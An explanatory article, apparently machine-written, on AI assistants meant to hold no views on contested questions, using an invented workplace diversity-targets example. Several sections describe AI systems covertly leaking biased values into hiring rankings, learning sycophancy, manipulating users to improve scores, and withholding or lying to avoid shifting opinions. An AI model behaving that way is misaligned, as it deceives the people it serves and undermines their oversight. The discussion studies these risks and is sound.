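# AI assistants designed to hold no views on contested questions

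## What it means for an assistant to hold no view

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. Nearly all of them are built on a large language model, a system trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues. The best-known assistants are general, so the same product drafts letters, explains tax forms and discusses abortion. Some developers and researchers would rather build *narrow assistants*, which do a bounded job, and want these to give no verdict where informed people disagree about values. Others want an assistant to present every side and withhold its opinions. Still others think neutrality is impossible, or want to give the assistant good values and let it act on them. Much of the disagreement is about what "no view" means, because people use the phrase for quite different things.

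An invented example helps to distinguish them. A company loads its staff handbook into an assistant so that employees can ask about holiday, expenses and parental leave. The company also wants women to hold 40 per cent of its senior posts by 2030. An employee who has just missed a promotion asks the assistant, "Are our diversity targets fair?"

### Contested, settled and sensitive questions

The employee's question is a *contested question*, one on which informed people disagree because their values differ, so no body of evidence settles it. Two colleagues could agree on how many women applied, how many the company promoted and what the targets changed, and still disagree about whether fairness means treating today's applicants alike or making up for how the firm treated earlier ones. Personnel records, by contrast, could show whether the share of women in senior posts has risen since the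 targets came in, even if staff argue hotly about it, and a lawyer could advise on whether the law allows the targets.

Some moral questions are treated as settled, just as some factual ones are. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested six commercial systems on political topics and decided in advance where a good answer should fall on a scale from 0 to 10. The target was the middle, 4 to 6, for abortion and Catalan independence. It was 10 for climate change, meaning the scientific consensus, and 10 for Nazism, meaning unambiguous condemnation. Whether to condemn Nazism is a moral question, but hardly anyone thinks an assistant should summarise both sides of it. Critics of neutrality emphasise that somebody has to decide which questions belong in which group.

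Sensitive questions differ from contested ones. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, distinguishes controversial subjects on which "reasonable people disagree" from personal matters where a careless reply could hurt and from requests that carry legal risk. If an employee asks whether a manager will find out about sick leave for depression, the question is sensitive, but the confidentiality clause in the employer's handbook answers it. An assistant that treats every uncomfortable subject as contested will withhold the plain answer this employee needs.

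Whether an answer is neutral also depends on how the request is worded. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, interviewed experts in fields such as journalism, law and intelligence analysis about what makes an AI answer neutral. The experts ended up sorting requests by type before judging answers, with separate standards for factual questions, instructions to argue one side, questions with a loaded premise, "should" questions and open-ended questions. If the employee asks for the strongest case against targets, to read out at a staff meeting, writing that case is neutral and declining to write it is a failure. The same text in reply to "Are they fair?" would be one-sided. An answer that presents both sides can also fail the standards if it treats a weakly supported claim as equal to a well-supported one.

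Even with these rules, people disagree about particular answers. When two experts independently labelled answers as neutral or not, their agreement was 0.72 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement on which way an answer leaned was 0.65, slightly below the minimum of 0.67 that Goldfarb and colleagues had set.

### Four replies to the employee

Suppose first that the assistant replies, "I can't discuss that." This is a *refusal*, a reply that declines to engage with the request at all. The employee learns little from it, not even whether the topic or the phrasing was the problem. Anthropic warns in its constitution against treating an unhelpful response as "an automatically safe choice", because it can deprive people of useful information or perspectives. In this case, the employee also doesn't get the name of the person in human resources who could have discussed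 the promotion.

A redirection does better on that count. The assistant points to the section on recruitment, quotes the target, explains that it applies to shortlists and not to final decisions, and gives a contact. The employee now knows the rule, which may have been half of what they wanted. They still don't know whether it is fair, and the reply may lean unintentionally, since the handbook presumably gives the company's reasons for the targets and no reasons against them. Pointing people to existing rules can favour whoever wrote them. Timoneda met a similar problem with Catalan independence, where the study scored the neutral-sounding phrase "resolve it within the constitutional framework" as leaning towards the union with Spain.

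A balanced summary gives the employee the arguments themselves. Defenders say that targets correct for informal networks that kept women out. Critics say that applicants should be judged on individual merit, and that targets place the burden of past wrongs on people who did not commit them. The assistant can also explain what would count as evidence for each side's factual claims. This approach gives the employee the most to think with, but it also requires the most from the assistant, which has to choose the arguments, their order and their wording.

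Finally, the assistant might say, "Yes, on balance they are fair," and explain why. An employee who wanted a straight answer gets one, with reasons they can use to judge it. This is a problem for the employer, because its own software has taken sides in a workplace dispute and somebody can quote the answer as company policy.

*Abstention* means giving no verdict on a contested question, whether through refusal, redirection or balanced summary. Researchers classify these responses differently. Timoneda counts answering without a position as refusal. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how models handle unanswerable questions, the standard example of abstention is "I don't know", which concerns missing knowledge rather than values. The grading instructions in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) also count a well-rounded statement of several perspectives as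 abstention in some cases. A high abstention rate in one study may therefore reflect behaviour that another study would score as an ordinary answer.

### Absent, withheld, or just not stated

When an assistant declines to take a side on diversity targets, it may have "no view" in either of two senses. It may have an *absent view*, meaning that nothing in it leans either way. Or it may have a *withheld view*, meaning that it has a lean that researchers can detect but does not state it. An employee who asks about the targets sees the same balanced summary in both cases.

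"View" here means the side a model takes when made to choose, or the side that shows consistently in its answers, and implies nothing about belief or experience. That restriction matters because some writers deny that models judge anything. According to *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), models produce text that can pass for human judgment by a mechanism that "is not itself a form of judgment". If so, no model has views in the human sense, but employees would still meet a consistent lean in a model that defended diversity targets in all of a thousand conversations.

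Philosophers study the human version of this puzzle under the name of suspended judgment. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, concludes that suspending judgment takes an attitude of its own, so an agnostic about God does have an opinion on the matter, a roughly neutral one. Believing neither a claim nor its negation is not enough. Cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgment about it, because the question had never come up and they could not have grasped it. Requiring that the person has also considered the question is still not enough, since someone may start thinking about it, be interrupted and forget it. Adding active resistance to forming a belief fails too, because a person terrified of spiders may refuse to form any belief about spiders' eyesight just to avoid thinking about them.

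A keyword search over the handbook is like the caveman because it has no concept of fairness. An assistant built on a general language model differs because it learned from text full of arguments about affirmative action. If it refuses the employee's question because a rule blocks the topic, it looks more like the person afraid of spiders, since the rule keeps it off the subject regardless of which side is right. A system can produce a balanced summary on instruction whichever way it leans, so the summary doesn't show that the system is agnostic.

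Friedman warns that someone who thinks there is no fact of the matter may reject both answers, and that this person is not agnostic. The warning is especially relevant to questions of value. An assistant that tells the employee "there is no right answer about fairness" has taken a position in moral philosophy, one that many people on both sides of the argument about targets would reject.

It is less clear whether withholding a view amounts to suspending judgment. In *Being Neutral*, McGrath distinguishes agnosticism from suspending judgment, defined as putting it off, and from refraining, defined as intentionally not judging. McGrath considers the objection that a guest who knows the food is bland might put the question out of mind to enjoy the conversation, and replies that someone who knows their mind is made up cannot rationally refrain from making it up. Flamini (2024), by contrast, defends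 a kind of suspension that is a mental act compatible with belief. In *Suspension and Scepticism*, Freitag and Zinke (2026) dispute Friedman's starting point, arguing that the sceptical traditions asked people only to refrain from belief and disbelief, given suitable preconditions, and not to adopt any further attitude.

The useful part of this literature for assistant design is its attention to reasons. Agnosticism usually rests on the state of the evidence. Developers who want abstention mostly appeal to the assistant's role, as Anthropic does when it asks Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions the way most professionals who deal with the public do. A receptionist who follows that norm may still have firm opinions about diversity targets, because the norm applies only to what the receptionist says at the desk. A developer who copies it is therefore asking the assistant, at most,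 to withhold its views. Designing an assistant that has no views would be a further step, and showing that it had succeeded would require separate evidence.

### How a language model becomes an assistant

Whether an assistant has a lean depends on how developers make it. Timoneda describes the usual stages, starting with *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large collection of text. The model picks up facts and styles of argument this way, but it does not yet answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?" it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", as in a list of quiz questions.

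*Post-training* turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it on requests paired with good responses. Few pairs can be enough; researchers have taught models to follow unfamiliar instructions with about 13,000, and even with 1,000. Next, the model writes several answers to each prompt, typically four to nine, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings, and developers train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers now also use AI systems for some of the ranking.

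If the rankers prefer a balanced summary to a verdict on diversity targets, the model will tend to give balanced summaries. If they prefer answers that agree with the person asking, it will learn *sycophancy*, the habit of moving towards the user's stated opinion. The rankers work from a guide, and somebody at the company had to decide which questions it would treat as having right answers.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. The handbook company might use a few thousand questions and answers about leave and expenses. Or it might give the model written instructions instead of training it further. Another section covers methods for keeping an assistant to a job like this.

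The employee talks to a product, and the model is only one part of it. The developer or the company adds a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation, and often adds classifiers that flag or block certain messages and filters that alter replies. Anthropic trains its models to treat political viewpoints with equal depth and repeats this requirement in the system prompt on its own website. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) instructs the model to give facts rather than confident recommendations on legal and financial questions. It also lists reminders that the company may send to the model mid-conversation when a classifier flags a message. A business that builds on Claude can adjust some of this, for instance by switching off the default of balanced perspectives to run debate practice.

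When the handbook assistant declines to judge the targets, the cause could be post-training, the company's instructions or a filter. As Timoneda points out, an outsider usually can't tell which. The cause matters because a filter that removes verdicts from the output doesn't change the model behind it.

### Value judgments in ordinary tasks

The assistant stays silent on contested questions only when someone asks one. Suppose the human resources department starts using the same assistant to rank applicants for a team leader's post. One applicant has ten unbroken years of experience. Another has seven years, with a gap spent caring for a parent, and better references. To rank them, the assistant has to decide how much the gap counts, and people who disagree about diversity targets will often disagree about that for the same reasons. The department gets a numbered list that doesn't show how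 much the gap counted.

Summaries raise the same difficulty. An employee submits two pages about how her manager promoted three men she had trained. "The employee alleges sex discrimination in promotions" is a fair one-line summary. "The employee is dissatisfied with recent promotion decisions" is also accurate, but a busy reader is much less likely to open an investigation after reading it.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *value leakage* for cases where a model's values influence an answer against the user's stated or implied wishes. It calls the leakage covert when a user who took the model's statements at face value would think the answer unbiased. It cites Karvonen and Marks (2025) as the closest earlier result. In that study, models in realistic hiring tests favoured female and Black candidates and did not mention this in their written reasoning.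 Someone who supports diversity targets might welcome the direction of that bias, but the employer who asked for a neutral ranking did not get one and could not tell this from the output.

Changing one detail that should not matter and comparing the results over many runs can reveal such an influence. The department could, for example, submit the same application under a man's name and a woman's. A difference in the results suggests a lean, but the lack of a difference is harder to interpret. Betley and colleagues note that the model's values may not be affecting the answer, or the model may have no preference between those two options.

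### Three ways of detecting a view

The quickest test is *forced choice*. The researcher presents a statement such as "Diversity targets are fair" and allows only "agree" or "disagree" as an answer. Many studies use a graded scale instead. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), on political mimicry in language models, uses a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". These scores are easy to compare across models, but the format can create part of what it measures, for example if a model tends to agree with any statement it is given. *Framing the Narrative* therefore collects free-text answers too.

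Researchers disagree about how much the forced-choice format distorts results. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites three groups with different findings. One found that models' choices drift towards random once researchers correct for the order and labelling of the options, another that cultural effects grow stronger without fixed options, and a third that the two formats roughly agree. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), no model differed significantly from human judgments on a rating scale, but nine of eleven did in open-ended answers, most of them by endorsing restrictions more than people do. A forced-choice result is good evidence of what a model picks when it has to choose, but weaker evidence of what the employee will read in an ordinary reply.

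Giving the model a way to avoid choosing doesn't fully solve this. The moral dilemmas in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) included the option of flipping a coin, but models chose it far less often than people expressed indecision. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite problem, that merely adding an extra option could make models abstain on factual questions they were able to answer.

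*Open conversation* is closer to what the employee does. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which a scripted user revealed a political identity in small talk, asked the question, pressed twice for a direct answer and then asked the system to guess the user's ideology. Whether a system took a position was scored separately from which position it took. This matters because a system that refuses everybody, one that gives everybody the same balanced answer, and one that tells liberals and conservatives what each would like to hear can all average 5 out of 10 on abortion. The conversations also included a trivial question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza, on which every system moved towards the user's opinion. Timoneda infers that restraint on politics is a policy rather than an inability. That seems right about the ability to take sides, but it doesn't follow that a system which declines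 to judge abortion has an unstated view about it.

A conversation shows only what an assistant puts into words, so researchers can use a *probe* to look for views it doesn't state. They feed a model many statements whose leaning they already know, record the model's internal activity for each, and train a simple classifier to tell the two leanings apart. They can then apply the classifier while the model writes a balanced summary or a refusal. Ling and colleagues found that when their models abstained on factual questions they could have answered, the middle layers still carried the correct answer and the later layers overrode it. This is some reason to think a probe could find a withheld view. But questions of fairness have no correct answer to recover in that sense, and a model needs some internal representation of both positions just to describe them. A probe that detects "supports targets"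 during a balanced summary may have found a withheld view, or only the position the model was describing at the time.

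## The case for keeping assistants as tools

Long before today's assistants, some writers on AI safety proposed building systems that inform and compute but have nothing to gain from any answer. People would ask the questions, read the replies and make every decision themselves. These writers mainly worried about losing control of very capable machines, and whether the machines held opinions was a side issue. But it is natural to hope that the same design would also produce assistants without views, because a system with no stake in an outcome seems to have no reason to take a side.

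### Google Maps as a model for AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in a post why GiveWell would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. As he understood it, the institute assumed that a machine far more intelligent than people would be an *agent* that acts to maximise a utility function, a measure of how good each possible state of the world is. The institute hoped to find a utility function that would be safe for people. Karnofsky put the chance of catastrophe from such a machine above 90 per cent, even if a hundred highly intelligent and experienced people had checked the safety argument, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

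His alternative was the *tool*, and his example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. An agent and a tool both start by calculating which action would do best on some parameter, given the data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool shows it to the user, along with its expected effects and the runners-up. Programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation. Google Maps isn't designed to make drivers follow its routes, so misleading them would serve no purpose.

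*Tools versus agents*, a short discussion, describes a hypothetical AI that is told to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. If killing everyone scores higher, an agent does it, whereas a tool lists both plans and a person chooses the cures. The example is crude, but it shows where human judgment comes in. The tool needs no opinion about which plan is better, as long as its scores don't hide one and someone reads the list.

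### Oracles and bounded services

Also in 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Thinking inside the box*, a paper on controlling an *oracle*, which is an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They found considerable difficulties in controlling even an AI this restricted. Karnofsky thought that people who discussed oracles usually made the mistake of imagining an agent with its own drives that humans had locked in a box. The tool he described had no drives, so it didn't need to be confined.

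The difference matters for criticisms of oracles. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists several from Bostrom's later work. An oracle might steer its users towards easy, useless questions, or it might change the world to make it simpler to predict. A system would have reason to do either only if it were trying to improve its score. An ordinary route planner, for example, doesn't try to keep drivers on the motorway to make their journeys easier to forecast.

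In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether anyone needs a single mind-like system. He proposed comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task and together do whatever people want done, including developing new services. Some of the services could be agents, but the collection would not be one. To design an aircraft part, for instance, one component would discuss the client's wishes, another would turn them into a technical specification, and a third would generate candidate designs, simulate them and score the results. None of these components would be tasked with improving itself or with making the world better by some overall measure. Developers would also have a reason to keep each component on its task, since time spent on anything else is wasted.

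Drexler adds that a bounded job does not require bounded knowledge. A translation system translates better if its training covers law, cooking and football, even though it uses that knowledge only to translate. The same is true of the handbook assistant, whose underlying model was trained on a great deal of text about affirmative action that it will never need for questions about parental leave. Language models differ in one respect from what Drexler described in 2019, because a single general model now provides many services that he expected separate systems to provide. Companies still sell that model in bounded roles, but the bounds now come mostly from instructions and extra training, and the same model could do much more.

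### How Scientist AI would work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most detailed recent design, a *Scientist AI* that would explain the world without trying to change it. Its *world model* produces theories of cause and effect that could account for the observed data, and its *inference machine* uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the group, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to pursue this approach.

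The world model gives each theory a weight rather than settling on one. The weight is proportional to the probability of the data if the theory were true, multiplied by a starting weight based on the theory's simplicity. Simplicity is measured by the theory's length in bits, in some chosen language, and each extra bit halves the starting weight. This is Bayes' rule with a version of Occam's razor built in.

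Suppose the handbook company's records show that more women reached senior posts after the diversity targets came in. One theory is that the targets caused the rise. Another is that a wave of retirements opened up posts when many experienced women were ready for them. The second theory takes one more bit to state, so the first starts with twice the weight. If the records are also twice as probable under the first theory, it ends up with four times the weight, or 0.8 against 0.2.

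Suppose a manager asks whether the share of women would fall if the company dropped the targets. The inference machine receives the question with a candidate answer, here "yes", and returns a probability. If a fall is 90 per cent likely under the first theory and 20 per cent likely under the second, the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. A model that had adopted only the better theory would have returned 0.9. Bengio and colleagues regard this kind of overconfidence as a safety problem, because ordinary training lets a network rely entirely on one of several equally good explanations, and the neglected one may be the one that predicts harm.

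Nobody can list every possible theory, so in practice a neural network would approximate the average. It could train largely on artificial examples generated from the world model, and with more computing power its answers should get closer to the single correct probability. This is still a research plan, and according to the paper, researchers have tried the necessary methods only on short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than the leading models. The more modest short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing model to generate explanatory hypotheses and use it to check risky requests.

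The claim that Scientist AI has no goals depends on how Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness. They treat agency as a combination of intelligence, *affordances* (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program meets this definition because it prefers winning, while a classifier trained only to match its data does not. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, reduce the affordances to giving probabilities, and remove the goals. It would carry no aims from one query to the next, and because each query has one correct probability, it could not choose an answer for its effect.

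### What such a system could say about fairness

A language model learns what people write, and Bengio and colleagues propose a system, Scientist AI, that would separate this from what is true. If the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appears in the training data, the system should treat it as evidence that somebody wrote it, perhaps sincerely, and separately estimate whether it is correct. The paper gives "Different experts have different opinions" as an example of an honest statement the system might make.

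The employee's question about diversity targets fits this scheme once someone rephrases it as a different question. The system could say what follows from a stated premise, for example that if fairness means an applicant's sex must never affect a shortlist, then a target that changes shortlists is unfair. It could estimate how many of the company's staff would call the targets fair, or how a particular philosopher would probably answer. It could also estimate the probability of consequences, such as the company reaching 40 per cent by 2030. An employee who got all of these answers would know much more than one who got a refusal, but would still have to decide which premise to accept.

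Problems arise if the employee asks the question as it stands, "Are they fair?", and the system tries to return a probability. It would have to weigh two definitions of fairness, equal treatment now and redress for the past. The personnel records don't help, because they are equally probable whichever definition is right. So the starting weights decide the matter, and those depend on length. If the first definition happens to be three bits shorter, it starts with eight times the weight of the second and keeps it, and the system reports that it is about 89 per cent likely to be correct. That is a verdict on a contested question, produced by counting bits. (Some philosophers would say that people's moral opinions are evidence about moral truth, which would give the data something to do. Others reject this, and an assistant that assumed it would again have taken a side.)

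A designer could avoid the problem by having the assistant accept only questions about facts, logical consequences and people's opinions, and ask the user to supply a premise for anything else.

The restriction makes assistants less useful to the many people who ask whether something is fair without a premise in mind and want help finding one. An assistant that offers them several premises still has to choose which ones to include.

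### Answers that act on the world

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied to Karnofsky within the year, arguing that the problem with a tool lies in its second step, where it explains its result. A route is easy to show on a screen, but if a tool recommends a DNA sequence and says the resulting protein will cure a cancer, no human can check by eye that the protein will fold as promised. The user has to trust the answer or demand one that people can understand. To meet that demand, the system has to predict what the user will believe after reading each possible explanation and choose between explanations on that basis. It is then choosing its words for their effect on the world, specifically on what the user believes.

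An AI system with a badly chosen target can do harm without any malice. For example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that death is near and certain. The patient gives up treatment and dies. The disease is gone at no cost and the forecast was accurate, so the system has met its target. "Just give advice" is easy to write in English, but the objection is that nobody has written it in mathematics without leaving some gap of this kind.

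Karnofsky already gives part of a reply in his post. Neither calculating nor summarising is an instruction to maximise anything, so there is no reason to expect deceit. That is convincing for software like Google Maps but less so for a system that has learned by trial and error which explanations work. Drexler's answer is more precise. Let *p* be the chance that a client follows the advice, *u* the value of the result if they do, and *v* the value if they don't. A system optimised for results maximises *pu* + (1 − *p*)*v*, so whenever *u* is larger than *v*, it gains by persuading the client, which raises *p*. A system optimised for results *given that the client follows the advice* maximises *u* alone, so it gains nothing by raising *p*.

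Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the company adopts it and nothing otherwise. A candid summary gives it a 50 per cent chance of adoption, and a rosy one gives it 90 per cent. A system that aims at results scores the candid summary at 5 and the rosy one at 9. Under the conditional rule, which counts the plan's value assuming it is adopted, both summaries score 10. This rule neither rewards nor penalises distortion, so a developer would need a separate measure of accuracy to prevent it.

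Developers of current assistants don't follow the conditional rule very closely. They reward answers that human or AI raters prefer, and a rater's preference is much like a client's acceptance. Drexler foresaw a commercial version of this problem, warning that if developers compete to produce the output most in demand, the most popular advice may be the most seductive. Training for approval is therefore enough to make an assistant sycophantic, even if it has no goal of its own.

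Predictions can also change what they predict. A published election forecast, for example, may affect who votes. Bengio and colleagues would have Scientist AI answer for an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence, so that it could not make a forecast come true by announcing it. This removes the incentive to manipulate, though people could still react to the forecast. A second copy of the system could check whether releasing an answer would breach ethical guidelines, such as by swaying an election, and withhold it if so, but somebody would have to write those guidelines.

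Even a tool with no preferences about streets, such as Google Maps, affects which ones fill up. Branwen points out that directions are meant to be followed, and when thousands of drivers each take the route that is quickest for them, they can slow traffic for everyone. Los Angeles residents have complained about this for years.

Choosing what to report has a similar effect on opinion. A manager who asks only how the targets changed women's promotions will get a correct number but learn nothing about the men who missed out, while one who asks only about the men will form a different impression. Scientist AI rightly leaves the choice of question to the user. But a product that writes a one-page briefing on the targets has to choose which facts to include, and a rule requiring correct probabilities doesn't determine which ones.

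### Competition from agents

Branwen's own objection is that tools will lose to agents, for two reasons. The economic one starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about bottlenecks. If a person's check takes half the time of every trading decision, automating the rest can at most double the speed. As the software improves, the person accounts for a growing share of the delay and eventually of the errors. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and the human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings.

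The other reason is that a system that can choose its next piece of data often needs far less of it to learn. Closely locating a cut-off point on a scale of 1,000 steps takes around a thousand random examples, but only about ten tests if the learner picks each one to halve the remaining range. Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, since it can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when holding back is best. It also concerns only performance, while the case for tools was about safety.

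Much of what Branwen counts as agency takes place inside the computer. When a neural network selects which part of a document to focus on, that is an action in the essay's sense, but it affects nothing outside the computer. A tool can do all of this. It can't collect data or run experiments on its own, but Karnofsky had suggested a substitute. The tool treats its existing data as fixed and, if more would help, displays a recommendation to gather it and explains why. Bengio and colleagues similarly expect Scientist AI to design experiments for people to run.

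Both sides cite AlphaGo, a Go program that learned first from human games and then surpassed the best players by playing against itself. Branwen concludes that acting beats passive study, while Bengio and colleagues conclude that a system that knows the rules of its world can generate its own training examples. The two readings are compatible, since AlphaGo did act, but only on a simulated board. It is harder to say how many real tasks have rules that anyone can write down, as Go does. A company's promotion process does not, and a system would need a good model of the people involved before it could learn about that process by simulation.

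Drexler expected the economic pressure to hand over control to vary with the kind of decision. He thought people would do so where speed is critical, as in missile defence or financial trading. Strategic decisions leave time to think, and a system able to make an excellent decision could also suggest several excellent options, so senior people would gain little by giving up their authority. Most contested questions that reach a board or a parliament, such as whether a company should adopt diversity targets, also leave time to think.

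Now that agents are widely used, the economic argument looks largely right about work that people want finished rather than explained. Companies have agents write and test software over many hours, and few customers would go back to a program that only suggested each edit. Karnofsky expected tools to be the default because nearly all software worked that way in 2012, but this has not held at the leading laboratories. The evidence for the argument about learning is more mixed. Language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting text, without acting on anything, and developers then used trial-and-error training to make them good at long tasks.

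None of this is much of a problem for the handbook assistant. An employee who asks how many days of leave remain only needs to read the answer, and doing so holds up no one else's work. The pressure to turn the assistant into an agent comes when the human resources department wants it to fill a vacancy rather than provide information about applicants. Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI as a guardrail for such cases. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action above a set threshold, and it would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. They concede that a user could turn Scientist AI itself into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and having another program carry out the answers. Whether an assistant remains a tool therefore depends partly on the people who connect it to other systems.

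### Having no goals and having no views

A goal is a preference about how the world turns out, whereas a view is only a tendency to favor one side in answers. A system can have either without the other.

A system can easily have views without having goals. Bengio and colleagues say that a language model trained only to match human text is not goal-directed. But if such a model completed the sentence "Diversity targets at work are" a thousand times, and 700 of the completions were favorable, it would have a lean. That lean would come from its training text, not from any goal concerning the targets. The paper also says that a classifier counts as having a preference if its designer deliberately gives one class double weight, but not if it faithfully matches its data. If the data are the past decisions of managers who marked applicants down for career breaks, the faithful classifier will mark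 such applicants down too. It has no goal by this definition, but an applicant who had taken time off to care for a parent would still have good reason to call it biased.

Tools of the kind Karnofsky describes calculate which action would maximise a parameter, and the choice of parameter is a more obvious place for a view to enter. For a route, the parameter is usually travel time, and few drivers object. For a promotion policy, it might be the number of women in senior posts, the average rating of those promoted, or the number of complaints, and the employees disagree mostly about which of these to choose. If the user picks the parameter and can see it, the tool's answer is conditional in the same way as "if fairness means this, then the policy is unfair". If the developer picks it and the screen shows only a ranked list, the answer becomes an unconditional judgment on the contested question.

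A system can have goals without holding views. A chess program, for example, tries to win and takes no side on abortion. But this is only possible when the goal touches few contested matters. An agent told to fill a team leader's post has to decide whether a career gap should count against a candidate. A tool could instead show the department two rankings, one that penalises the gap and one that doesn't, and leave the choice to them. Goals therefore tend to bring views with them once the work reaches matters on which people disagree, and this is a better reason to keep an assistant a tool than any claim that tools are neutral.

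It is less clear whether having views gives an assistant goals. A model could defend diversity targets in every conversation without trying to spread them, just as an encyclopaedia can contain a slanted article without having a goal. In practice the two can be hard to distinguish, because a leaning that shifts a ranking without anyone noticing (value leakage) has much the same effect as a small goal would. Anthropic doubts that removing an AI's values would make it safe.

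Current statements about human control mostly concern what systems do. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, released in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to the trade publication THE Journal. The draft, which Microsoft had not yet used in training, requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These provisions would satisfy much of what Karnofsky wanted from a tool, but they don't require silence on contested questions. A model could obey all of them and still tell the employee that the targets are unfair.

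## The case for presenting every side and keeping opinions back

Most large AI developers sell general assistants that people ask about everything, so these developers can't avoid contested questions by limiting the assistant to narrow tasks. Their stated policy is that the model should engage with every political topic, describe the sides fairly and not volunteer an opinion. If an employee asks whether their company's diversity targets are fair, the assistant should give the arguments on both sides, and it should write a speech for either side on request.

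### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, uses political discussion to show why a model needs defaults, including a neutral stance. Each rule has a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule in conversation, a user must ask explicitly to override a user-level rule, and hints from the context are enough to override a guideline. The blog commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule and "No topic is off limits" as a guideline.

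Because of the rule's level, the model may adjust its tone if the employee mentions that they run the company's women's network, but it must keep an objective point of view unless they ask for a one-sided answer. A model that followed the rule perfectly would therefore not be sycophantic about politics.

Fair treatment of people is a root-level rule in the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI illustrates it with two identical proofs of Pythagoras' theorem, one from Mike and one from Maria, which should get the same mark. The rule does not justify avoiding facts about groups, and refusing to give average test scores by ethnicity counts as a violation.

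The same edition covers instructions that companies add. Unless a company has marked an instruction as confidential, the model must not quietly apply it in a way that misleads the user. OpenAI's example is an assistant that may use only metric units. When someone asks for the distance to the sun in miles, it should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. By analogy, if the handbook company tells its assistant never to judge the diversity targets, the assistant should tell the employee that it can't give a verdict, and not just provide a summary as if it were unrestricted.

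OpenAI often revises its Model Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which are common in political questions. In March 2026, OpenAI described the Model Spec as partly a target and said it was not claiming that its models already follow it perfectly. The rules are good evidence of what OpenAI intends, but tests are needed to show how its models behave.

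Anthropic's guidance for Claude leads to much the same behaviour, but Claude may decline to share an opinion on a contested question without denying that it has one. This avoids a problem of honesty, because a forced-choice test or a probe might contradict a model that says "I have no opinion on diversity targets". The reply "I'd rather not say" is compatible with both having no view and withholding one, although it may make the employee wonder what the model is keeping back.

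### Reasons for holding back

The most concrete reason is that models can change how people intend to vote. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an experiment from early 2024 in which people of all political orientations talked about politics with several language models. Afterwards they were up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. Nobody had told the models to persuade anyone, but their instructions invited them to include their "own subjective thoughts". The experiment is therefore fairly direct evidence about models that volunteer opinions, and weaker evidence about models that keep them back.

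A developer who wanted the model to take sides would also have to decide which side it should favour on every issue and in every election worldwide. It is hard to see what authority a company would have to do that for customers who disagree with each other. Refusing to discuss politics would avoid the decision, but it would limit users in a way that OpenAI, for one, does not want. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presents the February 2025 revision as a commitment to letting people explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions.

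Another option is to train a model to have no effect on anyone's opinions. A developer could repeat the voting experiment many times, adjusting the model until vote intentions stopped moving. Stray points out that such a model would resist any change in a user's opinions, even one that good evidence ought to produce. It might argue against the user, hide important information or lie to prevent such a change. A rule to state only true facts is not enough either, because the choice of facts can still mislead.

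### The US federal requirement

President Trump's July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" seeks to limit federal purchases of language models to those that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", according to *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study of seven chatbots by the Brookings think tank. The order allows models to express judgments that a user's prompt calls for, so a federal employee could still ask for a one-sided speech. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance requiring agencies to write the two principles into their contracts.

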